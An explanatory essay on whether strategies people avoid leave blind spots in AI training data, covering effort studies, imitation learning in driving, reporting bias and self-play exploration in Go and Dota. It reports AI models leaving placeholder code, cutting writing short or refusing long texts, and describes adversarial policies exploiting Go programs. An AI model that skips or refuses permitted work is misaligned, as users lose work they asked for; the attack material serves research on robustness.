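# Behaviors humans avoid because they are costly as blind spots in AI training data

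## How could human reluctance leave a gap in what an AI learns?

In machine learning, a program learns to do a task from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, trains mostly on text that people have written. A driving system may train on recordings of people driving, and a game program on moves from past games. After enough examples, the program can usually handle new cases too, at least if they resemble the old ones. *Coverage* is the extent to which the training data represents the situations a system may encounter in use.

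All training data has gaps, and most are harmless. A *blind spot* is a harmful gap, a kind of situation that is rare or absent in training and in which a system fails despite being strong elsewhere. The most famous case is in the board game Go, where an amateur can learn a trick that beats programs far stronger than any human professional.

One proposed source of blind spots is human reluctance. The hypothesis has four steps:

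1. Some strategies work, but people avoid them because they are tiring, tedious, embarrassing or forbidden.
2. Records of human behavior therefore contain few examples of them.
3. A system that trains on those records handles such strategies badly.
4. An opponent who does not mind the cost, quite possibly another machine, can use them against the system.

Psychologists and economists have good evidence that people avoid such strategies. It is much less certain that AI systems handle these strategies badly as a result, because a program can do well in situations that were absent from its training data.

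### A model of what people leave undone

Psychologists commonly treat a choice as a weighing of rewards against costs. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, count physical pain, lost money, social exclusion and effort among those costs. On the account that Gheza, Kool and Pourtois (2023) give in *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort*, people mark down a reward by the effort they expect it to take. A person then uses a strategy only if its expected gain minus its cost beats the same figure for the alternative. If V is the prize, p the chance of winning it and c the cost, the condition is:

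p(new) × V − c(new) > p(old) × V − c(old)

Suppose a prize is worth 100. Ordinary play wins it 50% of the time and takes no extra effort. A tedious strategy wins it 60% of the time, but a person finds the tedium as bad as losing 20. For a machine, carrying out the same strategy is equivalent to losing 1.

| | Chance of winning | Expected gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
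| Tedious strategy, person | 60% | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Tedious strategy, machine | 60% | 60 | 1 | 59 |

People rightly stick to ordinary play rather than use a tedious strategy that wins more often. That strategy therefore never appears in the record of human play, but an AI uses it at once.

The tedious strategy adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning, which is worth 10 when the prize is 100. Anyone who minds the extra effort less than losing 10 should use it. Someone who minds it as much as losing 20 should use it once the prize passes 200. The gap in the record therefore depends on the stakes as well as the strategy, which would be absent from games played for 100 but common in games played for 1,000.

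Kool and colleagues asked 43 people to choose 500 times between two decks of cards. Each card showed a number, and its color told the player which of two easy questions to answer about it. The question usually stayed the same from card to card in one deck but changed nine times out of ten in the other, which made that deck more tiring. The decks paid equally. Thirty-six of the 43 people (84%) chose the easier deck more often. Even people who made more mistakes on the easier deck tended to prefer it, so they were not simply avoiding errors. Participants also believed the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they were not trying to finish early.

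On average, though, they took the easier deck only 68% of the time, whereas the model, strictly applied, predicts 100%. A mild dislike of effort seems to make a behavior rarer without eliminating it, so a record of what people do may still contain a few thousand examples of a rare strategy rather than none.

It is hard to dispute that effort is unpleasant. *The unpleasantness of thinking* (2024) pooled 170 studies with 4,670 subjects and found a strong link between mental effort and bad feeling across continents and very different tasks. All of the studies used the same questionnaire, so the finding concerns what people report feeling. Evidence on what they choose comes from experiments like those with the card decks. Da Silva Castanheira et al. (2026) extended these to gambling choices, which are closer to strategy than sorting numbers is. In three experiments with 199 people, participants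 preferred pairs of gambles that were easy to tell apart in value.

Two findings limit this argument. Gheza and colleagues found that people felt relief at escaping a hard arithmetic task, but that people who enjoy thinking felt less of it. Such people will produce some examples of tedious strategies. *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing?* found little evidence across 12 studies that people avoid effort when the alternative is sitting idle. The model can account for this because boredom is also a cost, but it means that whether a strategy is "too tedious" depends on what else the person could have been doing.

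Computer crime gives a better idea of how the model applies outside the laboratory. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2021), Allodi, Massacci and Williams try to explain why attackers on the web concentrate on about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws in public databases. They propose that building a working attack on a new flaw takes a large effort up front, while reusing an old attack takes almost none, so an attacker waits until the old attack is no longer profitable. Their model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are simple to attack, and be slow to take up new ones. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec matched these predictions. Effort may not explain the whole pattern, since some of the other 49,900 flaws are no doubt worthless to criminals, but a preference for simple flaws is what one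 would expect if effort mattered.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the dogs' names for a million people would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) calculate an attacker's return as profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the attack. They point out that attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Suppose each victim yields $1 and attacking the small program costs $50,000 in skilled labor. The attacker would lose $40,000, so never tries. If a machine can do the work for $1,000, the same attack on the unchanged program earns $9,000. The program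 had a clean history because attacking it was unprofitable, so that history was not evidence that it was secure.

### Effort, norms and danger

Costs other than effort can keep a strategy out of the record, and a machine does not escape all of them equally easily.

*Effort cost* is the time, tedium or fatigue a strategy demands of the person using it, whether or not it wins. For a machine, the equivalent is computing time. The difference can be large. Before a war-game tournament in which each player designed a fleet of spaceships, an early AI program called Eurisko fought some 10,000 simulated battles of two to thirty minutes each, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. That is about 330 to 5,000 hours of battle. Most human players built about twenty agile, lightly armored ships with enormous guns. Eurisko won with a fleet that put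 defense ahead of offense. It is less clear whether tedium had kept people from that fleet, since they may simply not have thought of it.

A *norm* is a shared expectation that makes a behavior embarrassing, rude or forbidden even when it would work. In 1972 the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent students into the New York subway to ask strangers for their seats. *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?* (Luo, 2004) reports that 68% of the 41 riders who were asked without a reason gave up the seat or slid over. When the students added that they couldn't read a book standing up, the figure fell to 38%. The students found asking almost unbearable. One was afraid of vomiting, and an earlier volunteer had promised 20 attempts but made only 14. Milgram tried it too, and at first could not get the words out. Asking without a reason took little time and no money and worked about two times in three, yet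 hardly anyone on the subway did it.

Norms are not always so easy to isolate. In basketball, shooting free throws underhand looks childish, and Shaquille O'Neal, a notoriously poor free-throw shooter, refused to do it. Business Insider's *Shaq reveals why he never tried the underhand free throw technique* reports that O'Neal said he would "rather shoot 0%", and that Wilt Chamberlain's free-throw percentage rose by 10.9% in the season he shot that way. O'Neal also called the technique boring and denied that a couple of players' success proved it would work for anyone else. The norm, the effort involved and doubt about the gain all discouraged him from using it.

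People also avoid actions that risk damage or injury, so records of human behavior contain few examples of them. For instance, people rarely drive at a wall to see what happens. A program in a simulator can do so a million times for the price of electricity, but a robot on a real street could be damaged or hurt someone. The robot's builders face much the same risks as everyone else, so they may leave the same gap in its training data.

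### Systems that learn without people

Some systems learn by copying human records, predicting what a person did next in a given situation. Language models start out this way. In games, the main alternative is *self-play*, in which a program plays against copies of itself and shifts toward the moves that led to wins. Because the two sides improve together, the opponent is always about the right strength to learn from, as Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) explain in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. Self-play doesn't require any human games, and a dull game takes no more computation than an exciting one of the same length. At first glance, human reluctance should not affect what such a program learns.

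That makes self-play a useful test, but using it requires a way to measure how beatable a program is. A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent. *Exploitability* is how much more a best response wins against a strategy than it would win against perfect play. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always play paper, which wins half the games, loses a quarter and ties the rest. At a point per win and minus a point per loss, that averages 0.25 points per game. No strategy can average more than zero against perfect play, which picks each option a third of the time, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

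Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, too many for anyone to compute a best response, the strategy that wins most often against a given opponent. Researchers instead train an *adversarial policy*, which learns to beat one particular system rather than to play well in general. Its win rate is a lower bound, since the best response must win at least as often. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an idealized form of self-play ends at a strategy that nobody can exploit. Real programs stop well short of that, but Wang and colleagues expect training to have removed the easy exploits, so that the remaining ones are hard to find.

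Human habits can still affect what an AI learns through testing. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find failures before others do. Traditionally people do it, and they have the same limited patience and sense of embarrassment as the people who produced the training data. A strategy that nobody likes using may therefore be missing from both the training data and the tests that should have revealed the gap. An automated attacker, a program that proposes attacks and learns from the results, might fill that gap. One flaw in the Go program KataGo, which appears only under the scoring rules for games between computers, lasted for years. Gleave and colleagues suggest this may be because it never affected play with humans. This explanation is a conjecture and doesn't involve cost, since human players had nothing to gain from the flaw. But it shows how a program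 that learned by self-play could keep a weakness because of what people do and don't try.

### When a missing case does harm

A case missing from the training data does no harm if the system generalizes, meaning that what it learned from other cases gives the right answer in this one too. A driving system that has never seen a pink car, for example, will almost certainly brake for one. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who attacked KataGo, is quoted in Slashdot's *New Go-Playing Trick Defeats World-Class Go AI, But Loses To Human Amateurs* as saying that it "generalizes well to many novel strategies" but gets weaker the further a game strays from those it trained on. A missing case is therefore a blind spot only if the system also generalizes badly to it, so listing what people never do is not enough to identify a system's weaknesses.

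For a blind spot to cause regular losses, an opponent must also be able to bring about the situation the program misjudges. If no opponent can steer the game to some odd arrangement of pieces, a program that misjudges it will lose that way only by bad luck. The positions behind the best-known Go attack rarely arise between humans, but Gleave and colleagues found that a straightforward plan produces them reliably. Outside games, an opponent isn't always needed, since bad weather can put a car in an unfamiliar situation.

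### Four explanations for the same gap

A strong system may lose to a strange strategy because people found the strategy unpleasant and avoided it, but at least three other explanations could account for the loss.

If people avoid a strategy because of the effort or discomfort involved, it should work against competent people as well as against the machine. People should also start using it when the stakes rise or a tool removes the tedium, and those who mind the effort or discomfort least should start first. Milgram's request for a seat meets the first condition, since it worked on most of the riders.

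Alternatively, everyone may avoid the strategy because it loses to competent opponents. Good players would have tried it or seen its weakness, then rejected it out of good judgment. Playing the strategy against ordinary people tests this explanation. Wang and colleagues looked for a pattern in which the adversary beats the program, the program beats people, and people beat the adversary. They found this pattern, with their adversaries losing even to amateurs. This result counts against explaining the Go attacks by human laziness.

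A behavior may also be missing because the designers left it out. A poker program may solve an *abstraction*, a smaller version of the game with fewer bets or card groupings, instead of the full game. Engineers leave out some bet sizes so that the problem fits in a computer. In that case, the failures should begin where the simplification begins, and restoring the missing option should remove them, whatever human players do.

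Finally, the system may have had the case in training and still not learned it. Nim, a children's matchstick game, is the clearest example. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one heap, and in the usual version whoever takes the last match wins. Mathematicians have a complete solution, which starts by writing each heap in binary, so that heaps of 3, 5 and 6 become 011, 101 and 110. If every column contains an even number of ones, as it does here, the player about to move will lose against correct play. If the 6 is changed to a 7 (111), the last column has three ones, and the player to move can win by taking one match from that heap. The answer depends on whether a count is odd or even, so a player who looks at all the heaps but one may know nothing about who will win.

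Neural networks have great difficulty learning this sort of rule from examples. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes programs in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for chess and Go, that have serious difficulty learning Nim, especially on larger boards. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* adds that the predictions there are close to random despite heavy training. Human reluctance does not explain this failure, because people don't avoid the moves in Nim and the programs were not copying people. A sign of this kind of failure is that it persists in positions the system has practiced, or after engineers add more examples.

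Adding examples therefore helps distinguish a program that failed to learn a strategy from one that had too few examples of it, but it can't show why the examples were missing. If a program improves after training on a tedious strategy, that is equally consistent with people having skipped the strategy because it was tedious or because it was bad. To find out which, we need evidence about people, specifically what they do when the prize is larger and whether the strategy beats them.

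## What do people leave out of the record, and do models inherit the gap?

If human habits leave gaps in what an AI learns, the gaps should be easiest to find in systems that copy people. The best-documented case is driving. Good drivers stay in their lane, so recordings of their driving rarely show a car returning to its lane.

### Copying drivers who stay on the road

In the early 1990s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University worked on ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van. It used a 30-by-32-pixel camera image to score 30 possible steering directions. The network could learn a type of road from about five minutes of a person's driving. But Pomerleau pointed out in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the person drives down the middle of the road, so the training data never includes a view from anywhere else.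 The network will sometimes drift when it drives by itself, and it will have no examples of how to recover.

One way to show the network how to recover from mistakes is to have the driver swerve on purpose. In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau rejected this as time-consuming, because the driver would have to swerve in many different circumstances, and as dangerous in traffic. The same danger is why drivers normally avoid swerving. Someone would also have to turn learning off during each swerve, or the network would learn to leave the road as well as to return to it.

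Pomerleau made artificial examples instead. Software shifted and rotated each camera image 14 times, so that the van appeared to be up to 0.6 meters to one side and pointing slightly the wrong way. It then calculated the steering that would take the van from its pretend position to the point on the road that the human driver was heading for. If the van would miss that point by a distance d after driving straight ahead for a distance l, it should follow a circle of radius

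r = (l² + d²) / 2d

For example, a van that would miss by 1 meter after 20 meters should follow a circle with a radius of about 200 meters. If it would miss by 2 meters, the radius should be about 100 meters, which is a sharper turn.

Artificial examples can introduce new faults. Shifting an image leaves a blank strip at one edge, and Pomerleau's first method of filling it smeared the road markings sideways. The length of the smear predicted the correct steering well, so the network came to depend on it and drove poorly on real roads, where there was no smear. A more realistic way of filling the strip cut the steering error by 37% on 100 test images.

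Pomerleau compared three networks on 100 meters of bike path. The first, trained only on the original images, soon drove off the right side. The second, also trained on shifted images, stayed on the path but averaged 29 centimeters right of center. The third added a store of varied earlier images, which reduced the average to 3 centimeters. The first network had no examples of recovery, but Pomerleau attributed its failure to a long right turn at the end of its training, which had taught it to favor turning right. The experiment shows that variety helps, but not how much of the benefit came from examples of recovery.

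ALVINN also had gaps unrelated to what drivers avoid. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a later paper on the system, mentions that a typical four-minute training run included few if any passing cars, and that the network could drive erratically when one appeared. Passing cars were rare in the training data because the runs were short.

### How small errors grow

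A driver who drifts slightly and then corrects loses almost nothing. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why a program that copies an expert can do much worse.

Suppose a task has T steps, and the program picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the program would make about Tε mistakes in total. However, a mistake can put it in a situation the expert never encountered. It has no examples to copy there, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong too. A mistake at the first step then leads to T mistakes, one at the second step to T − 1, and so on. Multiplying each by its probability and adding them up gives roughly

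ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1) / 2

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, a program would make 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes didn't affect later steps, and about 5 if they compounded. For 200 steps the averages are 0.2 and 20, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of compounding mistakes. Formally, for a task of T steps and an error rate of ε, the program's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, if the loss at each step is at most 1. Many tasks stay below this limit, but in some the loss does grow with the square of the length.

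The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains on the recording.
2. The program performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each situation the program got into with the action the expert would have taken.
4. The program trains again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

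The program now has examples from the situations its own mistakes lead to. Suppose its error rate in those situations is ε, and one wrong action adds a loss of at most u when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Over a task of T steps, the extra loss is then at most about uTε. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T rather than T².

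Ross and colleagues tried this on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so karts can fall off. With ordinary copying, more laps from the human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because most of the laps were very similar and none showed how to recover. The kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training with DAgger.

They also tested it on *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a good distance away. The program that copied it often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where it had no examples to learn from, and again more data from the expert did not help. This complicates the hypothesis, because the planner could not get tired, embarrassed or frightened, yet it left the same sort of gap as a human driver just by being good at the task. A chess program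 trained on human games might likewise struggle in positions that strong players know how to avoid.

### ChauffeurNet and its synthetic mistakes

Recording much more driving did not solve the problem. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a paper from the self-driving car company Waymo, describes a network trained on about 60 days of continuous driving, or nearly 30 million examples. The network received a map-like view from above, with other vehicles drawn as boxes, and predicted the car's path over the next two seconds. A network trained only to copy the recordings would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it.

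Bansal and colleagues therefore altered some of the recorded drives. They moved the car by up to half a meter along each axis at the midpoint of a path, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point to the original destination. Some of these curves ran off the road or into other vehicles. The researchers kept them and added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so that the network could learn what to avoid. Altered examples counted a tenth as much as real ones, to keep the network from learning to swerve. In the final version, the network learned from the penalties alone, without imitating the human driver, on a random half of the training examples.

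They then compared five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each test. When the car started out of position near a bend, the version that only copied people recovered in none of the 20. Adding only the altered drives raised this to half. The penalties made no further difference until the researchers also gave less weight to copying, and then the car recovered every time. This comparison isolates the effect of the missing examples much better than the ALVINN work did, because nothing else changed between the first two versions.

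The parked car was harder. The final version hit it in 10% of trials, including some in which it approached so fast that it had little time to steer around it. All the other versions hit it about half the time. The final version was not the best behind a slow car, though, where it twice tried to squeeze past and clipped the edge of the road.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the networks on 10,000 recorded examples, measuring how far each predicted path was from the one the human driver took. The network trained only to copy human drivers did better on this test than the final version, although it drove far worse. A test made from recordings of good driving leaves out the same situations as the training data, so it cannot show how badly a network handles them.

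Imitation can also fail when the relevant cases are in the data. A network that receives the car's recent movements may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, because in the recordings braking always comes before stopping. When the network drives by itself, nothing starts the braking. The recordings contain plenty of stop signs, but the network has learned the wrong lesson from them.

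ALVINN and ChauffeurNet are old systems, so they are poor evidence of how well cars on the road in 2026 recover from mistakes. Bansal and colleagues said that ChauffeurNet was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning, and they expected that rare and highly interactive situations would need exploration in simulation. Research on driving by imitation has continued, for example in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025), which cites ChauffeurNet.

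### What nobody bothers to write down

Writers leave out what readers already know. The phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe", though breathing is far more common in life. Researchers call this omission *reporting bias* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013). *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on such text wrongly treated murder as the more likely event until researchers built large collections of common-sense facts to train them on.

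Kamath and colleagues looked for the same problem in vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions. Someone posting a photo from a match may write "at the game today!" but is unlikely to write that 37 people are standing behind a field. They expected captions to leave out where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. They searched for relevant words in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, and checked samples by hand to estimate how many captions really contained each kind of information. They then tested models with multiple-choice questions about each kind, but had the newer models answer the counting questions with a number.

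| | Position | Absence | Counting | Before/after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of LAION captions | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Score from guessing | 25% | 25% | 11% | 50% |
| A large CLIP model (ViT-H/14), trained on LAION | 26% | 13% | 60% | 59% |
| Molmo 7B-D, an open model | 88% | 41% | 84% | 81% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 98% | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CLIP model did best on counting, the most common of the four in its training data, although the counting questions came from that data. It did worse than guessing on absence, because it tended to ignore the word "not".

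Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models that differed in size and amount of training to test whether more data would help. Greater scale did not improve the models' answers about position or the order of events, and it only slightly improved their answers about absence. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding translated captions from other languages lowered three of the four scores, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out the same things.

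The paper's title is too strong for some of its results. Scale didn't overcome the problem in CLIP, but o1 was nearly perfect at two of the four tasks. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so it is unclear whether o1 did better because it was larger, because someone had collected the missing information, or because it was trained differently. o1 dates from 2024, and current models may have closed more of the gap.

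The strongest evidence that people were choosing to leave things out comes from an experiment in which Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 images under different instructions. With instructions from an existing dataset, 2% of captions mentioned something absent and 2% mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. People could easily supply the information, but had seen no reason to. Training on richer data helped a little. A model trained on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, scored 54.4% on the counting test, compared with 50.7% for one trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

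Writers omit these details partly to save effort, since "six cats" takes more work to write than "a group of cats", but mostly because readers don't care how many cats there are. This is quite different from avoiding an effective strategy out of reluctance, so reporting bias is stronger evidence that models inherit gaps than that reluctance causes them.

### Do models copy human shortcuts?

Evidence that people avoid mental work is more direct. In Kool and colleagues' card-deck experiment, people took the easier deck 68% of the time. Twelve participants said they had not noticed any difference in how often the decks switched tasks, even after hearing what it was, yet they took the easier deck 71% of the time. People may therefore leave hard options out of the record without knowing it. If so, asking them what they avoid will not produce a complete list.

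Later experiments also found that people tend to avoid mental effort, but the size of the effect varied. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a similar task in which 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more, so collecting data only from clever people would not obviously help. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, where the harder task involved judging quantities, people chose the easier option 87% of the time. Participants in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* were fairly indifferent between two tasks of similar difficulty. People in the first two experiments still chose the harder option 35% and 13% of the time, so effort avoidance on this scale would not produce a gap as large as the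 one in the LAION captions, where one in 1,000 described an object's position.

Language models might also inherit the shortcuts themselves. Programmers explaining a change to a colleague often write only the part that matters and leave a note for the rest. In 2023 users complained that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did the same when they wanted finished code, inserting comments such as "add logic here". *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, a report from the coding tool Aider, describes a test of 89 tasks that tended to provoke this. The model left such comments in 12 tasks, but in only 4 when it had to write its changes in a format that programs usually read. Aider's explanation is that the new format made the model's output less like a conversation with a person and more like data for a machine that cannot fill in gaps.

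This fits the idea that the model was copying a human habit, but it's weak evidence. The new format might have helped for other reasons, such as being simpler to write correctly. It raised the overall score from 20% to 61%, or by about 36 tasks, but the number of tasks with unfinished code fell by only 8. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than reduced "laziness".

Models also cut prose short. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 326 words when asked for 1,000, but came close to the target when the prompt pushed for detail. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that models asked for very long texts sometimes refused or supplied an outline instead, and concluded that inability was not the reason. Neither experiment separates imitation of human writing from other possible causes. Developers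 train models on ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer short ones. Developers may also discourage long answers because they cost more to produce.

Other models have the opposite fault. *Babbling Suppression* (2026) tested ten models on short programming problems whose solutions usually take 100 to 200 tokens (word fragments). Many of the models kept writing after they had produced a correct solution, adding explanations, test cases or nonsense, sometimes until they reached the 1,000-token limit. This would be odd behavior for models that had inherited a human aversion to work.

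A better test of copying compares what a model writes with what was in its training data. This is rarely possible, because few developers publish the data. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) found that only two of the 50 best models on one coding leaderboard had open training data. They used smaller models whose training code came largely from a public collection. For each of 16,899 small mistakes that programmers had made and later fixed, they checked whether the collection contained the faulty version, the corrected version, both or neither.

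When the models completed the code, they reproduced the faulty line far more often than the corrected one. Having the faulty line in the training data made this considerably more likely, while having the corrected line there barely helped. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found that OpenAI's Codex was up to twice as likely to write known faulty lines as known correct ones, but did not check whether each had been in the training data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' result is the best evidence here that models repeat what people got wrong. However, the dataset contains only places where a person had made a mistake, so the surrounding code may make the error likely whether or not it was in a model's training data. The dataset also records slips, which are different from shortcuts people take to save effort.

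Not all of a model's errors come from people. Human programmers seldom call undefined functions or write an if/else statement with the same instruction in both branches, but *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) describes both errors in code written by models.

### Can models fill the gaps by combining what they know?

Models can sometimes fill gaps in their training data by combining things they have seen. A model that has seen black shoes and brown horses can recognize a black horse. Kamath and colleagues argue that vision-language models handle unusual pairs of color and object well because black looks much the same on a shoe as on a horse, and because the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. They argue that "before" is harder to learn because the moments before a game look nothing like the moments before an exam. If they are right, the number of missing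 combinations matters less than whether the parts keep the same meaning in new combinations.

The results for the coding models offer some support for the reply. In about two thirds of the pairs of faulty and corrected code that Al-Kaswan and colleagues examined, neither version was in the training collection. The researchers also measured the probability that the models assigned to each part of a line. Two measures, based on the least and most probable parts, consistently favored the corrected code, even when only the faulty version had been in the collection. In that case, though, other measures favored the faulty code, and the models still wrote the faulty line more often. So a model can learn signs of the right answer from other examples and still repeat the mistake that people made.

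## Why does a system that plays itself not try everything?

A program trained by self-play learns mainly from situations that arise in its own games. As it improves, it stops playing moves that seem bad, and so does its opponent, which is a copy of itself. This can leave gaps in its training data much like those that human reluctance might cause, even though the program doesn't copy human records and isn't affected by fatigue or embarrassment.

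### How AlphaGo Zero trains

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play in 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess and shogi. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain that AlphaGo Zero combines two jobs that earlier versions gave to separate neural networks. A policy network assigns a probability to each move, and a value network estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

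1. **Search.** Before each move, the program examines possible continuations. The policy suggests which moves to look at, and the value network judges the positions they lead to.
2. **Play.** The program plays a move that the search examined often, and continues like this for both sides until the game ends.
3. **Learning.** The policy shifts toward the moves that the search favored, and the value estimates shift toward the actual result.
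4. **New games.** The updated network plays the next batch of games, provided it beats the current best one.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Even if every training game had lasted the maximum 722 moves, they would have contained fewer than 4 billion positions. That is a tiny fraction of the positions possible in Go, so the network has to generalize to all the others.

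The search is just as selective. At each step it follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions examined after that move, P is the probability from the policy, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. An untried move starts with a Q of 0. Suppose c is 1, one move has a Q of 0.5, and an untried move has a P of 0.001. AlphaGo Zero examined about 1,600 positions, which Go programmers call *visits*, before each move. Even at the end of the search, the untried move's score is only 0.001 × √1,600 = 0.04, well below the other move's score of at least 0.5, so the program never tries it.

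To counter this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the probabilities for the current move and chooses its first 30 moves partly at random. But Wu (2019), who introduced KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, observed that noise may not be enough, because the search might drop a good move after a poor first evaluation. KataGo therefore gives each move it tries at least √(2PN) visits, where P is the move's probability and N is the total number of visits. For a move with a probability of 5%, that is about 8 visits out of 600.

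Every AlphaZero game also starts from the opening position. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, point out that this limits exploration of positions later in the game. Their program, Go-Exploit, starts some games from positions it has saved from earlier games or searches. It learned faster than AlphaZero at Connect Four and at Go on a 9-by-9 board. This suggests that limited exploration slowed AlphaZero's learning, although the experiments measured strength in ordinary games rather than resistance to strange strategies.

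*Search-contempt* (2025) gives the example of a chess position that the network rates as good for White when it is really good for Black. The ordinary search never visits this position, so it does not appear in the training games and the network does not learn to correct its error. The paper's modified search is designed to find such positions.

### A game with two moves

In one example game, the first player chooses L or R. L ends the game and gives the first player 1 point. After R, the second player can make a good reply, which gives the first player 0, or a bad one, which gives the first player 3. The second player loses whatever the first player gains. With perfect play, the first player chooses L.

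If the second player makes the good reply with probability q, R earns 3(1 − q) on average, so it earns more than L only if q is below two thirds.

| Chance of a good reply | Average from R | Most the first player can earn | Exploitability of the second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At the start of training, the second player replies at random and R earns 1.5, so the first player chooses R and the second player gets practice replying to it. Once the second player makes the good reply more than two thirds of the time, R looks worse than L. The first player then stops choosing R, so the second player stops practicing the reply.

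This does no harm if the second player still makes the good reply 70% of the time, because nobody can gain by choosing R. But the first player may have stopped choosing R too soon. A second player who replies at random will make five good replies in a row one time in 32, and R then looks worthless although it earns 1.5 on average. Or the second player's replies to R may get worse later, since training on other positions changes the same network. Self-play would not reveal this, because R no longer comes up, but an outside opponent who chose R could earn up to 3.

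Occasional random moves fix this in a game this small. If the first player tries R in 1% of games, the second player gets about 100 examples in 10,000 games. But if a strategy needs ten unusual moves in a row, each with a 1% chance, it will occur by chance only about once in 10^20 games.

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and a powerful monster called Roshan waits at a fixed place on the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's agents were too weak to kill Roshan early in training, so they learned never to approach it. They still avoided it later, when they might have been strong enough to win. OpenAI responded by varying Roshan's health at random, so that it was sometimes easy to kill.

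### Going around in circles

Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies without getting better overall. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about its program for the video game StarCraft II, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If the current version always plays rock, the next learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the next rock again. Each version wins every game against the previous one, so tests against the previous version would always show progress, even though every version would lose every game to an opponent that plays the move that beats it.

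One solution is *fictitious self-play*, in which each new version learns the best response to an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. Suppose the first version plays rock and the second plays paper. Against an equal mixture, paper earns 0.5 points per game, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the third version plays paper again. Once the mixture contains enough paper, scissors becomes the best response. Over time the mixture approaches one third of each, which nobody can exploit.

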